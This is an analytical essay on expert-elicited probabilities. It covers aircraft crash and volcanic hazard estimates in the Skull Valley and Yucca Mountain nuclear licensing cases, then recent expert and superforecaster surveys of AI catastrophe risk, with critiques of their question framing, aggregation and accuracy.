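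This would cut the probability of a crash into the casks by about 85% and bring it below one in a million.

The officers based the 90% figure on Air Force reports of 121 F-16 crashes. They judged that 61 of the crashes could have happened in the kind of flying done over Skull Valley. The pilot had kept control in 58 of those 61, or 95%, and the officers lowered the figure to 90% to be cautious. Utah objected to leaving out the other crashes and calculated that pilots had kept enough control in only 58% of the full set.

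The officers had settled on the other figure, 95%, before examining the reports and without any statistical analysis. They relied on their confidence in pilots' training, the minute or more that a pilot would usually have, and the slight turn needed to miss the site. They offered 15 crash reports as examples to support the figure. The board pointed out that 15 out of 126 reports is 12%, and the officers answered that they had not relied mainly on the reports. The 12% is not a good estimate either, because the Air Force had not written the reports to record whether pilots avoided things on the ground.

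The NRC staff supported the consortium, noting that no report described a pilot who had the time and opportunity to avoid a site and failed to. Utah replied that this showed only that no such failures had been reported, and that the same reports showed pilots making mistakes despite their training. The staff also lowered the assumed share of pilots who avoid the site from 99% to 80%, which raised the crash probability about 2.5 times. They concluded that the probability was "not highly sensitive" to the 95% figure.

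But a factor of 2.5 matters a great deal when the estimate is close to the cut-off. The table assumes that the standard formula gives exactly four in a million per year and that pilots keep control 90% of the time.

| Pilots in control who avoid the site | Crashes into the casks, per million years |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6 |
| 83% | 1.0 (the cut-off) |
| 80% | 1.1 |
| 12% | 3.6 |

The consortium needed a figure of at least 83%, and the lower end of the staff's own range would have failed.

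In its *Partial Initial Decision* (2003), the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board rejected Utah's argument that nobody could add a factor to the staff's formula. It also accepted the three officers as experts, but held that the consortium, which had the burden of proof, had not proved the value of *R*. Without that factor, a crash was likely enough that the consortium had to address the risk, which it could do by persuading the Air Force to change its flights or by showing that the casks would withstand a crash.

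The board's decision was sound, because a licence would have rested on a single number, without a range, that three officers with similar careers had agreed on before they looked at the evidence. The nine steps in the NRC's 1996 guidance are meant to prevent this, but they applied only to waste repositories. A better procedure might not have produced a different number, but it would have shown how much the officers disagreed and how much they would change their estimates when shown contrary cases.

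The consortium then relied on the strength of its casks. In February 2005 the board ruled in its favour by two votes to one (NRC 2005), although about 7,000 F-16 flights still passed down the valley every year. According to NEI Magazine, a nuclear trade journal, the board found the casks durable enough to keep the chance of a radioactive release within federal limits even if a jet hit them. The Commission authorised the licence that September, and the NRC issued it in February 2006. The consortium never built the site, because the Interior Department refused the approvals it needed.

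The change of argument made the probability much easier to defend. The chance of a release is the chance of a crash multiplied by the chance that the crash breaks a cask open. If the chance of a crash is four in a million per year, the site meets the cut-off as long as no more than one crash in four would break a cask. Engineers can calculate how steel and concrete respond to an impact, and opponents can check their work, but nobody had a comparable way to check predictions of how pilots would behave in their last minute before ejecting.

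### Admitting an expert and believing one

In ordinary federal trials, the judge screens expert testimony before a jury hears it. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge considers whether the expert's method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, how often it gives wrong answers, whether standards control its use, and whether the field generally accepts it. The Federal Rules of Evidence don't bind NRC licensing boards, but the boards use those rules and *Daubert* as guidance. The NRC's own rules admit only evidence that is relevant, material and reliable.

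Screening expert testimony matters less at the NRC because there is no jury to mislead. Two of the three judges in the 2003 decision were technical members. A board can let an expert testify and then give the testimony little weight, as the 2003 board did with the officers.

An applicant's opponents must meet the same demands. In 2001 the board dismissed Utah's concerns about commercial aircraft without a hearing because the state's expert had offered no concrete scientific analysis to contradict the consortium's. An opponent who only asserts that a probability is too low, without such analysis, may never get to question the people who produced it.

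Elicited probabilities for very rare events would be difficult to admit under a strict version of *Daubert*. The volcano panel at Yucca Mountain followed a written procedure that much of the field accepts, and outsiders can read each expert's reasons. But nobody can measure the error rate of a procedure for estimating the probability of events expected once in tens of millions of years. A board that required a known error rate would have to exclude the panel's estimate, even though the NRC's rules require DOE to estimate such probabilities and no better method exists.

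Boards do not have to follow the NRC staff's guidance on elicitation either. The Atomic Safety and Licensing Board explained in 2003 that boards are independent of the staff and bound only by the Commission's regulations and decisions. Parties may also challenge staff guidance.

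## The updated volcano panel and the contested licence application, 2004 to 2026

The 1996 panel had allowed for a few old volcanoes hidden under the gravel of the valleys around Yucca Mountain. In 1999 the US Geological Survey finished measuring the region's magnetic field from the air, and the results suggested there might be many more. Basalt contains magnetic minerals, so a buried volcano slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field above it. But a fault that has shifted layers of older volcanic ash can cause a similar distortion, and drilling may be necessary to tell the two apart.

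Perry, Cogbill and colleagues, in *Updating an Expert Elicitation in the Light of New Data*, report about 20 of these anomalies that could have been buried volcanoes. Their location mattered more than their number. Young volcanoes east of the mountain, where none were known, could have raised the chance of a hit on the repository tenfold, because the volcanic zone would then seem to run through the repository. Another 20 volcanoes elsewhere would have raised it much less, by about 40% on one estimate.

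Hill and Stamatakos, who worked for the NRC's contractor, warned in 2002 that the region might have twice as many volcanoes as geologists had recognised. They wrote that an update of the elicitation "appears necessary for acceptable use in licensing". The NRC's 1996 guidance already called for re-examining an elicitation in such a case.

DOE convened a new panel in 2004 and paid for new data. A higher-resolution helicopter survey found 33 anomalies, and DOE began drilling ten of them, starting with those that could affect the hazard most. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* (2008) reports that most of the buried basalt was more than 5 million years old. The youngest buried volcanoes, 20 to 25 kilometres south of the mountain, were about 3.9 million years old, and there was no young basalt to the east.

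### What the update asked

The new panel included Bruce Crowe, the Los Alamos volcanologist from the 1996 panel, and Charles Connor, who had helped develop the NRC's own model of the hazard. Scientists from the NRC's contractor had declined to join the 1996 panel, but with Connor the update had at least one member from the rival school of thought.

DOE also asked about the next million years, which the 1996 panel had not considered. In *Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis Update (PVHA-U) for Yucca Mountain, Nevada*, one expert, Crowe, sorts the volcanic record of the past 11.5 million years into four cycles of activity separated by quiet gaps. The latest cycle began 1.1 million years ago and may or may not have ended with the eruption at Lathrop Wells about 80,000 years ago. For the next 10,000 years, he weights two possibilities, that this cycle continues or that the region is in a quiet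 gap with occasional eruptions. For the million-year period, he adds a third, that a new cycle begins, and changes the weights.

A new cycle could bring eruptions whose volcanoes are spread over more than 28 kilometres, which the current cycle has not produced. Such a wide cluster is more likely to reach the repository than a single cone. Crowe expects these clusters to make up a fifth of the eruptions with three or four centres in a new cycle.

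He gives no weight to magma that rises to the depth of the repository without erupting, because he thinks this is very unlikely. In 1996 George Walker had multiplied his counts by an average of 2.7 to allow for such events. Both experts gave reasons, and the choice between their approaches changes the estimate more than most of the drilling did.

### Fifteen, sixteen or seventeen in a billion

Comparing the two panels is harder because sources give three different means for the 1996 result, all based on the same ten expert judgments. The panel's own report gives 15 in a billion per year. DOE later changed the layout of the waste tunnels, which changed the size of the target, and its contractor recalculated the mean from the experts' original answers as 17 in a billion. *Update to the Probabilistic Volcanic Hazard Analysis, Yucca Mountain, Nevada* and a study by EPRI, the utilities' research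 institute, both give 16, which probably comes from an intermediate layout.

The table gives the distributions in billionths per year.

| Distribution | 5% point | Mean | 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 panel, original layout | 0.54 | 15 | 49 |
| 1996 panel, licence layout | 0.74 | 17 | 55 |
| Update | about 0.6 | slightly higher than 17 | about 100 |

The median fell slightly, from about 9 in a billion, so it stayed below the screening threshold of 10 in a billion. The mean was still above the threshold, and DOE still had to include volcanoes in the performance assessment.

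For the repository layout in the licence application, the upper end of the 1996 interval was about 74 times the lower end, and in the update it was about 170 times. The widening is surprising because DOE had just spent years collecting data, most of it reassuring. *The impact of new data on an expert elicitation* attributes the widening to a broader range of models of where and when volcanoes erupt, and to more complex ideas about the shape of an eruption.

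New evidence sometimes widens the uncertainty in an honest estimate, but on average it should narrow it. The drilling settled the question of young volcanoes to the east. If the interval still widened because experts considered more models, the 1996 interval was most likely too narrow, which the resampling tests could not have revealed. But the panel's membership also changed, so nobody can say how much of the widening came from the new evidence and how much from the change in experts.

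The wider distribution also explains how the mean could rise while the median fell. For a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, widening it this much would raise the mean by about 40% even if the median stayed the same. The real distributions have more complicated shapes, but the effect is in the same direction.

Under a rule that uses the mean, an applicant that investigates further and consults a wider range of experts may end up with a higher hazard estimate, even if the new evidence is reassuring. The rule is still sensible from the public's point of view, because DOE's ignorance counts against its application. But it gives an applicant little reason to reopen an elicitation that already supports its case, which is why the pressure from the NRC's side mattered.

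### Estimates from outside the panels

Several scientists had published much higher figures. The NRC's *Evaluating Igneous Activity at Yucca Mountain*, a 2008 report by the agency's advisory committee on nuclear waste, collects estimates going back to 1982, the earliest by Crowe and his colleagues. Connor's group later modelled how the eruption rate varies with distance from past volcanoes and with the density of the crust. Eugene Smith, a geologist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, who worked for the state, published estimates with Ho and with Keenan. Coleman, Marsh and Abramson checked the highest of these estimates in *Testing Claims About Volcanic Disruption of a Potential Geologic Repository* (2004).

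| Estimate | Hits per billion years |
|---|---|
| Crowe and colleagues, 1982 | 0.1 to 10 |
| Ho and Smith, 1998 | 11 to 28, or 314 |
| Connor and colleagues, 2000 | 10 to 100 |
| Coleman and colleagues, 2004 | 54 |
| Smith and Keenan, 2005 | 100 to 1,000 |

Ho and Smith's two entries come from the same paper. Models with a constant or a changing eruption rate gave 11 to 28 in a billion per year, and a Bayesian calculation gave 314 in a billion. Another of their papers reached 3,000 in a billion.

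Smith's argument starts from where the magma forms. DOE's scientists thought it came from pockets in the lithosphere, the Earth's stiff outer layer. Smith thought it came from the hotter, softer asthenosphere below. He compared the pockets to raisins, telling the Las Vegas Review-Journal that if the magma comes from the lithosphere, "Once the raisins are gone, volcanism stops." In the asthenosphere, the supply is practically endless.

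If the source is deep, the volcanoes near Yucca Mountain may belong to a much larger zone that runs from Death Valley to the Lunar Crater volcanic field in central Nevada. Smith and his colleagues found that eruptions across this zone peaked at about the same times, most recently between 1.5 million and 500,000 years ago. They suggested that another peak could come, and that eruption rates near Yucca Mountain could then match those around Lunar Crater, which are about four times higher.

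DOE's scientists replied that the two areas had behaved very differently for the past million years. Lunar Crater has about 80 volcanic cones from roughly the last 2 million years, and the Yucca Mountain region has eight. Their basalts also differ in chemistry, although Smith and Keenan suggested that rising magma could have picked up the difference on its way through the crust. Four times the 1996 panel's 17 in a billion is only 68 in a billion, and reaching 1,000 in a billion takes a further factor of about 15. Smith and Keenan expected part of the increase to come from buried volcanoes that future surveys might find.

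### A mountain without dikes

Coleman and colleagues checked the figure of one in a million per year against the mountain's geology. The mountain is almost 13 million years old, and nobody has found a basalt dike in the block that would hold the waste. If dikes crossed the block once in a million years on average, about 13 should have done so by now, and the chance of seeing none would be two or three in a million. They conclude that frequencies above 200 in a billion per year do not fit the evidence. At that limit, one would expect 2.6 dikes and have about a 7% chance of finding none.

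They also used the NRC's computer model to calculate that one hit in a million years would imply 40 to 96 eruptions in the surrounding region over the same time. Geologists know of eight in the past 1.8 million years. At that rate, the model also implies four to ten eruptions in the past 100,000 years, but Lathrop Wells is the only one.

The peaks Smith describes all fall within the past 10 million years, and none of them put a dike through the block. Smith could argue that past averages are a poor guide to a future peak, but the record is still harder to reconcile with his highest figures than with his general idea. However, a dike did intrude the Solitario Canyon Fault, at the western edge of the planned repository, more than 5 million years ago.

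The paper that rejected the highest claims still disagreed with DOE's panel. From the eight recent volcanoes, it estimated 54 in a billion, about three times the 1996 mean, with an upper bound of 97 in a billion. In 2007 Coleman and Marsh used the new drilling data and estimated 42 in a billion. Serious estimates therefore differed by about a factor of three, not the factor of 60 between 17 in a billion and one in a million.

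### Clark County's objections

In February 2009 DOE amended its licence application to include the update. Clark County, Nevada (2009), which contains Las Vegas, challenged the update with Smith as its expert witness.

The county's main objection is that the experts counted volcanoes on a map and projected the pattern forward. It argues that a volcanic system is three-dimensional, and that nobody can say where the next eruption will occur without a model of where rock is melting underground. The county quotes an admission in the update's report that "We lack such a complete geophysical perspective". It attributes the words to DOE, but they come from Connor's section.

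Connor also told the county that scientists had been asking since 1994 for detailed seismic imaging, which uses the speed of earthquake waves to find hot or wet rock at depth. Japan uses such images to assess possible repository sites. DOE had not commissioned images that detailed, and Connor thought that good ones could change the result "considerably". Crowe also did not use the existing images to draw his zones, because they were too coarse.

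This is the county's best argument, because the NRC guidance does not let elicitation replace obtainable data, and Nevada had warned in 1996 that DOE would use it that way. DOE had a possible defence in the NRC committee's report that seismic searches for magma chambers near Yucca Mountain had given no definitive results, and that the chambers might be too small and deep to detect. Better images might also have lowered the estimated hazard. The county could make its argument only because the procedure had required each expert to write down and sign his doubts.

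The county's second complaint, about the record before 5 million years ago, is weaker. The county accepts that the share of mantle rock that melts has been falling over the past 5 million years, which DOE's scientists took as a sign that volcanism is dying out. But it says the full 11-million-year record shows two such declines, so activity could pick up again. The county also says no expert considered long-term patterns, but Crowe's four cycles go back 11.5 million years, and he allows for a new one. He did leave the oldest cycle out of his detailed calculations, because its eruptions were larger and happened under different geological conditions.

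The county's last complaint is that the panel's map showed the wrong number of volcanoes in the Greenwater Range, and in the wrong places. The range, near Death Valley and within 50 kilometres of Yucca Mountain, has at least 24 volcanic centres from the past 5 million years, and their basalt has almost the same composition as that in Crater Flat. Surveyors had mapped the range to describe its borate deposits. Later mapmakers inferred the positions of volcanoes from that work without checking on the ground, and the panel received a copy of a copy of their map.

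The county estimated that including the range would enlarge the counting area by about a third and double or triple the number of volcanoes. The simple formula that divides eruptions by area would then give a hazard about 1.5 to 2.3 times as high. The effect would be much smaller for an expert who assumed that each volcano's influence fades with distance, as several did in 1996. A hearing could have dealt with this objection fairly easily, because geologists can walk the range and count its volcanoes.

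### DOE's answer and the empty chair

DOE replied that the panel had considered a range of models, including deep melting. The organisers had invited Smith to present his model at a workshop, but he declined "because of policy considerations". Kevin Coppersmith, who led the elicitation, summarised it for the experts instead. Clark County concedes that the experts heard the summary but complains that none of them turned the idea into numbers.

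Smith's absence weakens that complaint. A summary by the organiser is a poor substitute for a proponent's own defence of a model. But an opponent in a licensing case has reasons to stay away. If Smith had taken part and the experts had rejected his model, DOE could have cited this against Nevada at the hearing. Under the NRC guidance, experts should also record why they give a model no weight, and a board would have had to decide whether a few paragraphs in the report were enough.

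### Admitted for hearing

On 11 May 2009 three licensing boards, with nine judges in total, issued a joint order, LBP-09-06. It named the parties and listed the contentions the boards had admitted, including nine from Clark County about the 1996 volcano study.

The standard for admitting a contention is low. A party has to state its objection and the basis for it, show that it is relevant to the licence, cite facts or an expert's opinion, and point to the parts of the application it disputes. The boards decide only whether there is a genuine dispute to hear, so when they admitted the county's nine contentions, they did not rule on whether the panel's estimate was sound or too low. The county filed its objections to the update a month later, arguing that the old flaws remained.

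Dillon (2014), in *Yucca Mountain Design Meets NRC Regulatory Requirements, SER Volume Three Says*, recalls that in 2010 DOE, under a new administration, tried to withdraw the application and called the project "unworkable". A licensing board refused the request, but the case stopped the following year before the contentions were decided. According to *Hazards and scenarios examined for the Yucca Mountain disposal system*, Congress received recommendations for a new waste plan in January 2012, including seeking the consent of the communities that would host a site.

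### What the NRC staff accepted

After the court-ordered restart, the NRC staff published the volume of their review that covers the period after closure. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report Related to Disposal of High-Level Radioactive Wastes* (2014) finds "with reasonable expectation" that DOE has shown compliance. The finding covers the rule on performance assessments, so the staff accepted DOE's treatment of volcanoes for licensing purposes, which is narrower than concluding that 17 in a billion is correct.

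The staff had long had a way to avoid choosing between the estimates. In August 2000 DOE agreed to run its calculations a second time with a fixed frequency of 100 in a billion per year, about six times the 1996 mean. Because the average dose is nearly proportional to the frequency, the staff could scale the result to any other estimate, and they then regarded the question of probability as provisionally closed. The NRC's advisory committee disliked this approach because it thought 100 in a billion was close to the top of most published ranges, and that a single pessimistic figure does not show how uncertain the probability is.

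DOE's contractor had also argued that the staff's figure, 100 in a billion, belonged at the extreme upper end of any reasonable distribution. The figure was pessimistic, but not absurdly so, because the update put it at the 95th percentile, meaning the panel gave higher frequencies about a one-in-20 chance.

The earlier example of an imaginary eruption that gives a person 1,000 millirem a year from then on shows how the effect of this choice depends on the period. At a frequency of 100 in a billion per year, the eruption adds about 1 millirem to the mean annual dose by year 10,000, against a limit of 15. By the end of a million years it adds about 95, against a limit of 100. The real figure would be much lower, because the waste loses most of its radioactivity over that time. The advisory committee reported calculations in which the largest volcanic dose came from an eruption in the first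 thousand years and was a fraction of the limit. Still, an error in the frequency could matter far more under a million-year standard than under the 10,000-year standard that applied when DOE made its agreement with the staff.

The staff released their last two volumes on 29 January 2015. They recommended that the Commission not authorise construction because DOE had not met all the requirements, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Completes Yucca Mountain Safety Evaluation Report*. The unmet requirements concerned land ownership and water rights, not volcanoes.

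A favourable staff review does not decide a contested case, because the staff are only one party to it. According to the NRC's 2014 announcement, which beSpacific reposted, a final decision would also require more money from Congress, an addition to the environmental impact statement, hearings on the contentions and a review by the Commission.

At the end of 2026 the NRC has neither granted nor refused the licence, and the hearing has not resumed. No board has questioned Connor about the missing seismic images, or Coppersmith about the model he presented for someone else. The volcanic probability, which DOE took two panels and more than a decade to estimate, has never been tested at a hearing.

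If the hearing resumed, DOE would be defending judgments from 2008 or earlier. The county had already pointed to new seismic images from EarthScope, a national project that has placed instruments across the western United States. Connor wrote in his own assessment that the hazard would "likely be reassessed in the future using improved information".

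## Elicited probabilities of AI catastrophe, 2022 to 2026

The experts on the volcano panel could count past eruptions, but there has been no AI catastrophe on the scale that worries people most. Since 2022, several groups of researchers have asked panels how likely one is. For the years up to about 2030 alone, the panels' estimates range from one in 10,000 to more than one in five. Much of that spread comes from differences in what the organisers counted as a catastrophe and how they asked about it.

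### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It had 169 participants: 89 experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war, and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

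Because nobody can pay a forecaster in 2022 for being right about 2100, the organisers used reciprocal scoring for the long-range questions. Participants also predicted how the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and earned more if those predictions were accurate.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that by 2100 AI would wipe out humanity or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

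Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that months of argument did not materially change either side's views. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, since nobody would check a forecast for 2100 and embarrass them. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried the others were. That fits their explanation, but it doesn't show which side was wrong, and sceptics can look for confirmation too.

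Participants have offered more mundane reasons for the lack of convergence. The debate took place in written comments, replies could take more than a week, and there were dozens of questions to cover. About half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament is therefore weak evidence that people like these can't converge, though it is better evidence that they won't converge through written comments.

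Different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive explain only part of the gap between the two groups. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked what the risk of extinction by 2100 would be if AI could cheaply replace human labour by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the AI experts' from 2% to 6%. The gap shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so most of the disagreement was about what such an AI would do. Sceptics argued that killing everyone is very hard, since millions of people live in remote places and armies would fight back. Those who were more worried argued that people would hand over control because it was efficient, and might get only a few chances to make such systems safe.

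The choice of experts probably also mattered. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. People who think a danger is serious are more likely to study it, so it is hard to tell how much the experts' estimates reflect their knowledge and how much they reflect the concern that led them to the field.

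How the question is asked can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median probability given for human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but one in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts, who already had views, and on superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much smaller effect could explain the whole eightfold gap over AI.

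### Scoring the forecasters

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress, and that superforecasters had done so by more. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. Across that question and three on AI benchmarks, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and the experts 24.6%.

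The experts did worse than the superforecasters on other questions. They expected hydrogen from renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups were less accurate than simply predicting no change or predicting that current trends would continue. The median of all the forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

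These results do not settle the argument about extinction, because forecasters' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with how worried they were about long-range risk.

The experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% can't usefully be tested against the outcome. Humanity's chance of reaching 2100 without extinction from AI is 97% on the experts' figure and 99.6% on the superforecasters'. Survival would therefore favour the lower figure by odds of only about 1.03 to 1, and extinction would leave nobody to score the forecasts. Telling the two kinds of forecaster apart would take about a hundred separate events to which one gives 3% and the other 0.4%. If the 3% forecaster were right, there would be about a one-in-20 chance that none of the hundred happened.

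The results on AI progress can still change the risk estimates indirectly. The superforecasters had said they would raise their estimate more than fourfold if powerful AI came by 2070. If progress makes that more likely than they thought, they would have to raise their estimate to be consistent with their own answers, even though nobody can check the estimate itself.

### Slow progress and rapid progress

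The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public (*Introducing LEAP*). Its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results.

A catastrophe here meant AI killing more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The organisers asked experts for its probability in two scenarios. In one, AI progress by 2030 is slow and AI is a capable assistant. In the other, progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. For the slow scenario, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For the rapid scenario, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

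Splitting the question this way separates how fast AI improves from how dangerous it would be, but it gives a single probability only if someone assigns a weight to each scenario. If the slow and rapid scenarios were equally likely, with nothing in between, the figure for 2100 would be 6%. If the rapid scenario instead had one chance in ten, it would be 2.8%. The institute's first report on the panel misreported the weights. Forecasters had predicted how people would later judge the pace of progress, but the report presented their answers as the chance of each scenario. The institute revised the report in November 2025 after readers noticed the error.

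The panel's experts also disagree widely. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the panel's first report, found that differences between experts made up about half of the total variation in the forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other half. At Yucca Mountain, differences between the volcano experts made up only a third. The result of an AI panel therefore depends more on who is on it than the result of the volcano panel did.

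The organisers also asked about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. The superforecasters' low figures for extinction therefore do not come from a general habit of dismissing AI.

Even a well-drafted question can exclude events that matter to readers. Experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. The suspension did not meet the question's terms because Anthropic had already released both models.

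### Twenty-four risks and one sum

Another large study, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in June 2026. It surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which panel members answer separately, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

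The experts considered 24 risks, from privacy loss and fraud to weapons and AI that pursues unintended goals. Each expert rated only risks in their own field, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 people. For each risk, they spread 100 points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that is hard to count, such as the collapse of democratic norms. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions.

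Under business as usual, the panel's mean probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest figures were 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, all 24 risks stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%: those two, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the concentration of power.

Suppose the 18 risks are independent and each has exactly a 10% chance. The chance that at least one leads to catastrophe by 2030 is then

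1 − 0.9^18 = 0.85.

If the risks all occur together or not at all, the chance of at least one is 10%. With the published means, both ends of the range are higher. The chance can't be lower than the largest single risk, which is 21.5%. If the risks are independent, it is about 91% for the 18, and about 93% if the other six count at 5% each. Even with precautions, the same calculations give a range of 12% to about 80%.

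The MIT researchers did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. If someone used AI to make a biological weapon, for example, the attack could count both as dangerous capabilities and as weapons. "Competitive dynamics", meaning a race between developers, is more a cause of other disasters than a disaster itself. But the overlap is only partial, because environmental harm and the concentration of power are distinct from a pandemic. If the list amounted to three independent groups of risks at 20% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be about 49%.

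### What the panel can have meant

Few people who thought there was a 50% chance of a million deaths by 2030 would say only that precautions are "pragmatic." Other panels give far lower probabilities for similar-sounding events.

| Panel | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | to 2030 | 0.01% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years | to 2030 | 0.08% |
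| LEAP experts, rapid progress | The same | to 2030 | 1% |
| LEAP experts | An AI-driven event kills 50 people or costs $100 billion | to 2031 | about 15% |
| MIT panel, dangerous capabilities only | A million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm | to late 2030 | 21.5% |

The 15% is roughly the product of two medians, a 62% chance of such an event by 2050 and a 25% chance that it happens by 2031 if it happens at all. LEAP's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower than MIT's, and their monetary thresholds are the same. Yet the MIT panel gave a higher probability to one of its 24 risks than the LEAP experts gave to an AI-driven event of any kind.

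The money threshold may explain some of this. MIT's definition does not require the losses to come from a single event. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. Even in the slow world, the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026, $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031, which adds up to about $170 billion from 2026 to 2030. An expert who added up every year's fraud and attributed much of it to AI could call the total catastrophic without expecting any deaths. The MIT researchers raised the threshold from $10 billion while testing the questions because some of the risks already cost more than that each year.

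Experts may also have been thinking of harms with no agreed measure. Two people could watch the same five years and disagree about whether power had become catastrophically concentrated, so it may never be clear whether the forecast catastrophe happened.

The headline figures are means, which a few very high answers can pull well above what a typical expert believes. The MIT researchers report that the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe. Publishing the median for each risk beside the mean would show how much a minority of experts raised each headline figure.

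The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Someone with no idea who divided 100 points evenly among the five levels would give catastrophe 20%, which is close to the highest figure in the study. The layout could pull small probabilities upwards even if every expert answered more carefully than that. The percentages the public gave in the 2022 survey show how much a format can influence people who have little other basis for an answer.

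Finally, the panel was partly self-selected. Of the 826 people whose invitations the researchers could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. The people who answered may be more worried about AI than those who didn't.

The figures still have some value. The ranking of the risks is probably more reliable than the percentages, because respondents used the same five boxes for every risk. But reading "18 of 24" as 18 separate one-in-ten chances of mass death would be a mistake. Also asking the same people for the chance of at least one catastrophe of each kind of harm would have cleared up much of the confusion.

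### Breaking the question into steps

Nuclear analysts estimate the probability of a meltdown by tracing the failures that lead to it, and some AI studies now do something similar. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and how that chance would change if large language models passed certain tests.

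The median expert gave a probability of 0.3%, or 1.5% if the models matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Anyone who gives both numbers must think the condition is less than 20% likely, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already accounts for the full 0.3%. This is consistent with the panel's other answers, since most members did not expect such a model until after 2030.

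OpenAI's o3 model had already passed this test by April 2025. By the panel's own reasoning, the risk in 2028 should then have been nearer to 1.5%. But when the institute later questioned another panel about a slightly broader event, which also counted an outbreak that did $1 trillion of damage, the median was again 0.3%. The second panel had different members, so no expert contradicted their own earlier estimate, but the panel's median did not show the fivefold rise that the earlier experts had attached to a model passing the test.

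*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares that later panel of 77 people's forecasts for one step with the results of an experiment. A nonprofit called Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in building a virus. Some had only the internet, and the others also had language models. The median forecaster expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Superforecasters came closest, at 8% and 16%, and virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

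So forecasters had underestimated how well AI would do on tests and then overestimated how much it would help beginners with lab work. An expert who corrects for one of these errors may make the other worse. The trial also used models from the summer of 2025, which are now well out of date.

After the forecasters saw the trial results and each other's forecasts, their median probability of a large outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The range of answers also became much narrower. The middle half had previously run from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold spread. This is the clearest case in which measuring one step reduced disagreement about the overall risk. However, Parry and colleagues showed the forecasters the results and the other forecasts at the same time, so nobody can tell how much of the narrowing came from the trial and how much from people moving towards the group.

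For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of different kinds of attack. In each one, the expected yearly damage is

*damage* = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

They first estimated each factor for attackers without AI, using case histories and threat reports. Then, for one of the models, nine cybersecurity experts judged how each factor would change if AI could solve increasingly hard tasks on two standard hacking tests. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the procedure. Each expert first answers alone and writes down reasons, then the group discusses its disagreements, and everyone answers again without having to reach a consensus.

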